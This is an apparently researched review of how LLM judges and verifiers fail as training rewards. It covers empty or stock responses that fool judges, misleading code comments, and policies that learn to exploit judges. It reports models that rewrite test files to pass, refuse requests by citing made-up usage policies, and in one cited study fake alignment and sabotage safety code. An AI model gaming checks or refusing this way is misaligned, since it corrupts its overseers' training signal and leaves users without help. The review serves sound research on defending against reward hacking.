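Exact match is a more accurate grader on the hard benchmark than on the easier one, probably because it rejects nearly every response and more of the hard benchmark's responses are wrong. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a grader's errors come from accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones.

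Some disagreements with the labels also depend on convention. *AutoVerifier* gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are different answers to an exact computation but may count as the same in an applied problem that expects a rounded value.

In the study with the island example, a rule graded a small maths model's answers more accurately than an LLM judge did on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with mostly short answers. The rule rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Since at least 81 answers were correct, at most 419 were wrong, so the judge accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers. A judge is thus most useful where correct answers vary in form, and a good rule may grade short numerical answers more accurately.

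Some judges lean towards rejecting. Gupta and Joshi report that one reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Two judges with similar overall scores can also err in different directions. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares automated graders that check an agent's work against a list of criteria. The F1 scores of two graders, which combine both kinds of error in one number, were too close to tell apart, but one grader wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria than the other in each pass through the data.

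### Answers with no content

An LLM judge can accept a response that contains no answer, even when the judge has the reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after a policy they were training began to produce such responses. They used ten fixed responses. Some were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the others were stock words or phrases in four languages that announce a solution without giving one.

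The judge graded each of ten responses, none of which contained an answer, on about 18,000 questions from five datasets. Three of the datasets contain maths problems (GSM8K, MATH and the AIME competition), and two cover general subjects. For each question, the judge saw the reference answer and the response, and had to say whether they matched. It was instructed to say no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. Every yes was a false positive, because there was no answer to match.

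| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| 7B judge from Su and colleagues | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
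| The same, retrained with empty responses | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not predict how often it accepts empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B is more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on VerifyBench, but it accepted five times as many empty responses. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model had the lowest acceptance rate, but it hardly agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary answers. The rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

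Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the problem themselves, then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. If the two agree, the judge accepts the response. They saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this occasionally. The hypothesis also fits their results when they removed the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0 on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, one of the general datasets, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

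Another experiment also supports this hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's false-positive rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%, but the rate hardly changed on AIME (3.9% to 4.2%), where a model of this size can solve few problems. But the hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more empty responses on AIME (28.2%) than on the much easier GSM8K (4.7%).

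Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question when judging maths. But without the question, a judge can't determine whether 3.14 is an acceptable value for π.

They also tried retraining. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually says what the problem asks for, and labelled it as a wrong answer. They added these examples to the 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues had used to train their judge, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new examples. The resulting judge accepted almost no empty responses. Compared with Su and colleagues' judge, it was half a percentage point less accurate on VerifyBench but more accurate on VerifyBench-Hard (84.4% against 82.5%).

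Most of the improvement came from the ordinary grading data, which alone reduced the average from Qwen2.5-7B's 12.6% to 1.1%. The 20,000 added examples reduced it to 0.1%. But training a model as a judge doesn't guarantee a low average. General-Verifier, which other researchers trained on different data, accepted one of the responses on 87% of AIME problems.

Responses beyond the ten on Zhao and colleagues' list also fool judges. They searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to the English ones on the list, and GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases on half of the GSM8K questions. Gupta and Joshi describe another attack, which uses a judge's output probabilities to find words that make it accept wrong answers. It pushed false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They call this an upper bound because more realistic additions to an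 answer produced rates of 27.5 to 58% on Llama-based judges and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

The judges in Zhao and colleagues' experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and no one appears to have published a retest on the frontier models of 2026. GPT-5.4-Mini's 96.3% on VerifyBench doesn't show that newer judges reject these phrases, since Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% there. Newer models may well reject these particular phrases, which have been public since July 2025, but o1, already a strong reasoning model, accepted one of them on more than a third of GSM8K questions.

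### Solutions without a reference

Su and colleagues note that judging a solution without a reference is as hard as finding its first mistake. If the judge finds no mistake, the solution may still contain one.

One study in Gupta and Joshi's review measured how such a judge's errors depend on problem difficulty. The judge rejected 0.6% of correct solutions on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. The share of wrong solutions it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to see.

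If both of the worst figures applied at once, the judge would accept 51% of correct solutions and 83% of wrong ones, and training on its verdicts would steer the policy away from correct solutions. The two figures come from different parts of the data, so they may not occur together. But a policy trained on hard problems also gets stronger as it learns, so both changes can happen at once.

Judges are less accurate on harder cases even when they have a reference answer, but the drop is smaller than without one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.2% on VerifyBench to 84.3% on VerifyBench-Hard, and the newer GPT-5.4-Mini's fell from 96.3% to 90.3%.

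### Programs that nobody runs

Suppose a C++ program adds up 100,000 numbers, each up to a billion, and stores the total in a signed 32-bit integer. Its logic is right and it works on small inputs, but the total can reach $10^{14}$ and the variable can hold only about 2.1 billion, so the program prints wrong totals when the numbers are large. A hidden test with large numbers catches the bug even if nobody knows where it is. To catch it, an LLM judge has to notice the variable's type, check the input limits in the problem statement and work out the largest possible total.

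A judge could also trace the program on a few inputs, but this rarely finds a fault that affects only a small share of inputs. If the judge traces three random inputs without mistakes, it has an 87.5% chance ($1 - 0.5^3$) of exposing a fault that affects half of all inputs, but only a 27% chance ($1 - 0.9^3$) if the fault affects a tenth of them.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, measured how much harder nearly correct programs are to judge. They had several language models write programs in Python, C++ and Java for competition problems and ran them on about 25 tests per problem. They grouped the programs into lists of two to five, with exactly one program in each list passing every test. They trained judges of three sizes to pick out that program without running any of them.

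The judges trained only on easy lists, in which weaker models had written the programs and the incorrect programs passed at most half of the tests. Venkatkrishna and colleagues then tested the judges on four kinds of list, all from new problems. Random guessing would be right about 32% of the time, because every list length is equally common.

| Test lists | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
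| Easy, like the training lists | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Easy, programs by stronger models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Easy, with misleading comments added | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |
| Hard: wrong programs pass 70 to 90% of tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |

The largest judge loses 21 points when the wrong programs are nearly right, but only four when stronger models write them. Longer reasoning helps, as the 14B judge scored only 54.6% on the hard lists when its limit during training was 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384. The size of the drop on the hard lists is somewhat uncertain, because they come from only 137 problems and the easy lists from 456, so the problems may differ in difficulty. The lack of hard lists in training doesn't seem to be the main cause, because a 1.5B judge improved only slightly when Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained it on a mixture that included them.

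Picking the correct program from a list is also easier than grading one program alone, because the judge can rely on exactly one program being correct and can look for places where the programs differ. A reward also has to work for groups in which every program is wrong, and the Aletheia scores probably overstate how well a judge would do on those.

Comments in the code can also mislead a judge. Venkatkrishna and colleagues added labels or comments to pairs of programs and examined cases where three existing reasoning models changed their choice. Random changes would end on the wrong program half the time. When a comment called the correct program incorrect, 76% of the changes ended on the wrong program. When a comment presented the wrong program as the official solution, 73% did, and this share rose with model size, from 58% at 7 billion parameters to 85% at 32 billion. Renaming the variables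 had little systematic effect (56%). These percentages don't measure how often the models changed their choice.

Tests also misgrade programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accept 15.3% of the programs that a larger test suite rejects. On inspection, only about half of those accepted programs were wrong. A developer can reduce such errors by adding tests.

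*VerifierBench* (2026) shows that model-written checks, a possible compromise between judging and testing, can be useless for whole tasks. In one batch of 222 such checks for agents' work, 68 to 75 rejected every submission to their task, whether or not it was correct. These checks caused more than 93% of the false rejections in the batch.

### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

How a grading error affects training depends on what triggers it. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it is equally likely for all answers that are equally right or wrong, and systematic if it depends on a property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a property, but it can't learn to cause a random error.

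| Error | What it depends on | Can the policy learn to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict changes when it grades the same answer again | Chance | No |
| A check rejects every answer to one task | The task | No |
| A rule rejects an unusual notation | The answer's form | It can learn to avoid the notation |
| A judge accepts an empty response | The answer's wording | Yes, on almost any prompt |
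| A judge believes a comment that calls the code correct | The comment | Yes, on almost any program |
| A judge overlooks an edge case | The program and the problem | Partly, by writing code that looks right |

A check that rejects every answer provides no training signal on its task, which wastes computation but doesn't reinforce wrong answers. Rejecting decimals is similarly mild if the policy sometimes writes 0.028672 and sometimes 448/15625, because training will favour the fraction, which is equally correct. The harm is greater when the policy can produce only the rejected form, because its correct answers get no reward.

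False positives that depend on wording are more dangerous, because an empty response takes no skill to write and works even on problems the policy can't solve. Overlooked edge cases pose an intermediate risk. A policy can't easily target a particular oversight, but if a judge regularly misses overflowing variables, programs with that fault will receive the same reward as correct ones, and training won't discourage the fault.

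Asking for several verdicts averages out random errors but not systematic ones, which is probably why taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably protect the judges in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Using different models helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

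A judge's error rate on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to its safety as a reward. If the judge wrongly accepts answers that consist of a single punctuation mark, but the set contains none, its measured false-positive rate will not include those errors. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of answers at random may be safer to train against than one that wrongly accepts 1%, if that 1% share a phrase the policy can learn to write every time.

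## What happens when a model is trained against a judge?

Each wrong answer that a judge accepts during training makes similar answers more likely. The judge's average score can then keep rising while accuracy, measured by a check not used in training, stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported a similar pattern in 2022 for learned reward models, using a second model in place of the true reward.

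### An accurate judge that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw the pattern in maths in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. In their reward, a rule first compared the policy's final answer with the reference. A small judge model then graded only the answers that the rule rejected, to recover correct ones in unexpected notation. The rule hardly ever accepts a wrong answer, so nearly all false positives had to come from the judge.

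Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tried three judges, each with 1.5 billion parameters. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model. The second was the same model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 of its own gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's. The third was General-Verifier, which other researchers had trained as a judge. On a fixed set of answers that the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the second judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

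The table shows the policies' accuracy after training on each of three datasets. For the two maths datasets, the figure is an average over six maths benchmarks. For WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science, it is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Reward | DeepScaleR (maths) | Skywork-OR1 (maths) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
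| Rule alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rule and untuned judge | 57.3% | – | – |
| Rule and General-Verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rule and fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

Two of the judges added about 2 to 4 points to the score from the rule alone. The fine-tuned judge added almost nothing on one dataset and lowered the score on the other two. The maths scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate how badly the fine-tuned judge's runs ended. In its DeepScaleR run, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint, and those grades fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had learned to submit a single character or a long stretch of meaningless text. The reward and GPT-4o's grades also diverged after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified.

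GPT-4o is also a judge, so it is an imperfect measure of correctness. It agreed closely with two human graders on 1,000 ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa 0.93), but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepts some answers with no content. If it accepted such answers here, true accuracy fell more than measured accuracy did.

Part of the difference between the two judges may come from their prompts rather than from fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned judge the question, but gave the untuned one only the reference and the policy's answer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the question sharply reduced the number of empty responses that a judge accepted in maths.

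Huang and colleagues then tested many judges on 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. The results would not have predicted that the policy would exploit the fine-tuned judge rather than the untuned one. The fine-tuned judge accepted modestly more of the answers made of empty symbols (29.5% against 23.6%) but fewer of those made of meaningless text (10.6% against 20.8%). Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the untuned judge's weaknesses.

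They recommend judges that output a verdict directly over judges that first write out their reasoning. One such direct judge, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or less of most kinds of deceptive answer. When they trained a policy with it, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy reached 21.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 15.3% when trained with the rule alone. This result is encouraging but comes from one run with one judge. Qwen2.5-72B, which writes out its reasoning, accepted almost as few deceptive answers in the same tests.

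### Which loophole a policy finds first

A judge's flaw can affect training only if the policy sometimes writes an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure. If the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, a share $\hat{p}$ of them follow some pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern with probability $\text{FPR}$ (its false-positive rate), then

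$$\text{exposure} = N \, \hat{p} \, \text{FPR}$$

Exposure is the number of answers with a given pattern that the judge can be expected to reward in each step at the start of training. In one run, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. About 2.1% of them followed one pattern, which the judge accepted 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge wrongly accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but only 0.6% of answers followed it, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern by step 60, even though the judge was better at rejecting it.

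Lyu and colleagues studied 14 answer patterns, most of them from Huang and colleagues' tests. The patterns contain no mathematical work. They include lone symbols, random text, bare claims that the answer is correct, and instructions to the grader. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fit any of the patterns.

They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with fixed strings, one for each pattern. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these shares among the patterns, so that every pattern was rare in one version and common in another. This changed how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

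Each run then consisted of 300 GRPO steps on maths problems, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. A rule-based check recorded which answers were correct but was not used in training. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of test answers that followed it and were wrong but that the judge marked correct. They counted the pattern as exploited when this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

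The 36 main runs used seven judges. In 24 of them, four judges each graded the three policies on a hard and an easy set of problems. Nine more tested three further judges on the hard set only, and the remaining three used a policy without planted patterns. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how well four measures, all available before training, predicted the outcome. AUROC here is the chance that a measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one.

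| Measure | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC in the 24 runs with the first four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The AUROC of exposure is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate's, probably because many patterns never fool the judge and both measures rule those out. Exposure is more useful for predicting which of several real flaws the policy will exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, the pattern the policy exploited first was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy wrote most often. The value of 0.379 is below 0.5, which means that policies tended to exploit the judges that graded ordinary answers more accurately, though this result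 comes from only four judges.

The 12 runs are not fully independent because they start from only three versions of the policy. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six more runs, each from a new version with two planted patterns. The two patterns together made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. Exposure favoured one pattern, while one of exposure's two components favoured the other. They recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, the policy exploited the predicted pattern first, within the predicted range of steps.

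The results also help explain what Huang and colleagues saw. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same three policies on hard problems against the same two judges, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge every time and the untuned one once. The fine-tuned judge accepted one particular symbol on 63% of problems, and the untuned judge accepted it on 13%. An average over all empty answers hides this difference, and a policy needs only one string that the judge accepts. But Lyu and colleagues kept the original prompts, so again only the fine-tuned judge was given the question.

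### How soon exploitation starts

Exploitation began sooner when exposure was higher. A line fitted to the first exploited pattern in each of the 12 runs gives the step $t$ at which exploitation starts for an exposure of $x$:

$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x$$

An exposure of 2 gives about 140 steps, and an exposure of 4 gives about 70. The judges had rewarded the pattern between 234 and 804 times before exploitation started.

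The three runs without planted patterns used the judge that was easiest to fool, and none showed exploitation in 300 steps. That is too few steps to show that the judge is safe. Without planting, the combined exposure of all 14 patterns was below 0.03, even assuming the judge accepted every one. At that exposure, the fitted line predicts exploitation after roughly 10,000 steps. This estimate is rough because it lies far outside the range of the data.

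Batch size also matters. Huang and colleagues did not plant anything, yet their policy found an exploit. They sampled 8,192 answers per batch, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues, so an equally rare pattern would have appeared 32 times as often in each batch. Their policy was also a different and larger model, which may have written such answers more often from the start.

Closing one loophole may not help for long. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one of the patterns, much as a developer might patch a judge. The policy exploited another pattern in all four runs, and exposure predicted which one in three. When they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run, exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later. These policies had up to 13 other planted patterns to exploit, so an ordinary policy might take longer to find a replacement.

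A policy may later replace the first pattern it exploits with one that fools the judge more reliably, as happened in several runs. Once most answers in a group follow the first pattern, the average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can score above average.

### Exploits on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues found that the policy exploited judges only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. They made 12 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair used the same judge and starting policy, but one trained on hard problems and the other on easy ones. The policy exploited the judge on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none.

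On hard problems, the judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, compared with nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems, because an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantage would still have been about twice as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

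Whether training reinforces an exploit also depends on how often honest answers are rewarded. If a judge accepts a pattern 50% of the time, the pattern scores higher than the average answer on hard problems but lower on easy ones, where honest attempts succeed more often. Training then makes the pattern less likely on easy problems. When Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with a score that accounts for this effect, AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

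The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain some of the contrast. But if difficulty is the main cause, policies are most likely to exploit judges on the problems where developers most want graded scores.

Newer judges are not all harder to fool. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, accepted one of the strings on 85% of problems but almost never accepted the others. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted each string on at most 1.5% of problems. xVerify-0.5B, the smallest judge in the study, accepted each on at most 0.4%, and no policy exploited it. These results cover only 14 known patterns, and a larger policy might find another.

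### Judges of free text

A policy can also find an exploit that nobody planted when a judge scores free text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents run errands in the apps of a simulated phone. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference list. Code checks values that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and an LLM judge checks free text, such as the content of the reply.

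An agent trained with the verifier as its reward learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. The agent sent increasingly complicated template code instead of an answer, and the judge accepted it. On other tasks, the checks on exact values presumably made this harder.

Froger and colleagues added a second LLM check that judges the message's style and is the same for every task. They report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further ones, but they don't say how often the exploit had worked or how long they trained afterwards. In a set of 450 hand-labelled attempts by various models, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, but such a set can't rule out exploits that appear only after training against the verifier.

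*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't, using general chat prompts. Answers to these prompts can't be verified, so the researchers treated 0-to-9 scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those scores, trained policies against these small judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers.

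Policies trained against judges without reasoning kept scoring higher with the training judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges received very high scores from both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b. The two types of judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed set of answers, so agreement on fixed answers again failed to predict the outcome of training.

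The high scores came from another exploit. The trained models had learned to refuse the user's request, cite a made-up usage policy, and add an assessment praising the refusal. These responses earned high scores from the small judges, gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4.1, the standard judge of the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. A trained model based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

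Reasoning helped the small judges only if they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. They may have learned its errors along with its standards, which would explain why the same trick worked on both gpt-oss-120b and the small judges. For verifiable tasks, the experiment is mainly a warning about measurement, because Liu and colleagues would have reported a success if they had looked only at the withheld judge's scores. On a maths problem, a reference answer or a set of tests would have exposed the trick.

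### Judges that produced good models

Learned scores can also do well when measured by a real check. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that scores a program without running it. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with an ordinary pass/fail reward on DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 programming problems with reliable tests, and kept the programs it wrote during training. They paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed at least one, and trained the reward model to score the passing programs higher. They also trained it to give low scores to programs written for a different problem.

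They then trained new policies with GRPO, using rewards from either the reward model or the tests. Programs that did not parse received a reward of 0, and a transformation kept all other rewards above 0. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks that run the programs on tests. SkyworkRM is a general reward model and AceCodeRM is a reward model for code, both from other developers.

| Training data and reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
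|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| DeepCoder, tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepCoder, CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |
| DeepCoder, AceCodeRM | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| DeepCoder, SkyworkRM | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| KodCode, tests | 33.5% | 37.7% |
| KodCode, CodeScaler | 35.3% | 39.4% |
| rStarCoder, tests | 35.4% | 38.4% |
| rStarCoder, CodeScaler | 36.1% | 40.6% |

Training with CodeScaler gave better results than training on the tests in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Most of the gains are small enough that one or two could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all six are. The largest gain, for the 14-billion-parameter model on DeepCoder, may be partly due to a weak baseline. After training on the tests, that model solved slightly fewer MBPP problems than the 8-billion-parameter model (75.5% against 76.0%).

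CodeScaler needs no tests while the policy trains, but its quality depends on tests that Zhu and colleagues ran beforehand. Its reward is closer to a compressed version of DeepCoder's test results than to an independent assessment of code. It was also trained on programs that a model of the same family wrote during the same kind of training, so the new policies' programs probably resembled its training data. The two other reward models lacked this advantage, and both did worse than the tests. A policy that trained for longer, or that wrote very different programs, would be harder for CodeScaler to score.

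The comparison with tests is most favourable to CodeScaler on KodCode and rStarCoder, whose tests were machine-made and miss more errors. Averaged over the two models, its gains there were still smaller than on DeepCoder. Zhu and colleagues believe the gains come from the graded scores, which let the policy learn from differences that pass/fail results don't show. That is plausible, but a reward model can also correct for tests that accept wrong programs, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

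Even a reward model that gives graded scores seems to learn better from strict pass/fail labels than from labels that tolerate some failed tests. AceCodeRM was trained on pairs in which a program counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. When Zhu and colleagues built their pairs this way, the resulting reward model was worse both for training policies and for picking the best of several programs.

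Training against judges that compare an answer with a reference has also produced good models. Su and colleagues report that policies trained on their judge's graded scores clearly outperformed two much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on exam questions with free-form answers. This shows that training on a judge's scores can work well when a rule can't grade the answers. But the larger models had not trained on these questions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the graded scores contributed.

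Su and colleagues' judge still accepted a few of the empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A policy that seldom writes such responses could train against this judge for a long time without being rewarded for one. That would fit the idea of exposure, but it also makes one successful run limited evidence about a run with a different policy or more steps.

A judge has a larger advantage over a rule when the training answers are hard to verify. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared models trained with each and found that a strong judge became highly important for such answers. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Adding General-Verifier gained 2.0 points on DeepScaleR, where the rule accepted about 94% of correct answers from a strong model, and 3.6 points on WebInstruct-Verified, where the rule accepted only 47%.

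### Does learned exploitation spread?

A policy that learns to exploit one reward might go on to exploit others. The best evidence comes from tests that the policy can tamper with, since no comparable study exists for judges. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle that involved combining numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The models could edit both the solution file and the test file, so they could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check, which training didn't use, showed whether the solution was right.

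When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that hadn't cheated to imitate example solutions before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, though nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. After imitating these solutions, the models still almost never cheated, but that changed within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles and got worse at solving them honestly. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same examples but hardly ever cheated.

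To see whether the habit would carry over to other tasks, the researchers tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The models saw up to three tests per task, with the rest hidden. The table shows how many of the programs that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. GPT-5-nano judged which programs cheated, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

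| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 17% |

Qwen3-8B's rate had been 3% after it imitated o4-mini's solutions, so nearly all of its increase came from reinforcement learning. The models also cheated differently on HumanEval, where they hard-coded outputs. On the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had rewritten the test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards, not just one trick.

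The percentages would also rise if training made the models worse at honest programming, but this can't easily explain the whole increase. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had cheated just as often as before, its honest successes would have had to fall to about a twentieth of their earlier number for the rate to rise from 3% to 38%. Khalifa and colleagues also reduced the reward for cheating on the puzzle while keeping the rest of the training the same. As the reduction grew, the model's rate on HumanEval after training fell from 38% to 15%, so a good part of the increase must come from rewarded cheating.

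They also prevented the habit from forming by removing the cheating solutions before the model imitated them. The model then almost never cheated during the same reinforcement learning, and it solved more puzzles than under any other remedy they tried. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports another experiment with the same puzzle. Training on the test result alone again quickly led to cheating, but the policy cheated very little when it was also trained on a reward learned from demonstrations, even though 10% of those demonstrations contained cheating.

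Hard-coding outputs on another programming task is still similar to the original behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) concerns a spread to behaviours that are not ways of passing a test. As Khalifa and colleagues summarize it, versions of Claude that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to pretend to share their trainers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code meant for safety work. Khalifa and colleagues did not look for these behaviours in their own models, and they leave open whether a small share of cheating examples could lead to them.

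## How much reward error can training tolerate?

Some policies learn to exploit their judge, while others improve despite their judge's mistakes. A simple model of random errors shows why many mistakes do little harm, and what changes when the mistakes depend on how the policy writes its answers.

### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a judge accepts each right answer with probability $t$ and each wrong one with probability $f$, and nothing else about the answer affects the verdict. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

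$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = f + (t - f)\,c$$

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and 0 to the rest. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are right, the mean reward is $f + (t-f)p$. On average, a right answer scores $(t-f)(1-p)$ above the mean and a wrong one $(t-f)p$ below it. With a perfect check, these distances would be $1-p$ and $p$. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by $t-f$ but keep its direction as long as $t$ is greater than $f$. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones leaves 70% of the signal.

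GRPO loses more than this on hard problems, because the errors also raise the standard deviation $\sigma$ that it divides by. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by $(t-f)/\sigma$. If half of the answers are right, the judge in the example reduces this gap from 2 to 1.41, again about 70% of what a perfect check would give. If only 10% are right, $\sigma$ rises from 0.30 to 0.44 and the gap falls from 3.33 to 1.58, or 47%.

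Rad and colleagues then model how the share of wrong answers to a single prompt changes over a long training run. In their model, this share shrinks towards zero if $t$ exceeds $f$, has no tendency to change if the two are equal, and grows towards 100% if $f$ exceeds $t$. So as long as $t$ exceeds $f$, random errors affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificial errors in the reward. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when $t$ exceeded $f$ and fell when $f$ exceeded $t$.

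Real runs stop early, however, and in the model, learning slows markedly late in training if the judge sometimes rejects right answers. Cutting the share of wrong answers to a tenth of its current level then takes about ten times as many updates in total, compared with 3.2 times as many if the judge never rejects a right answer.

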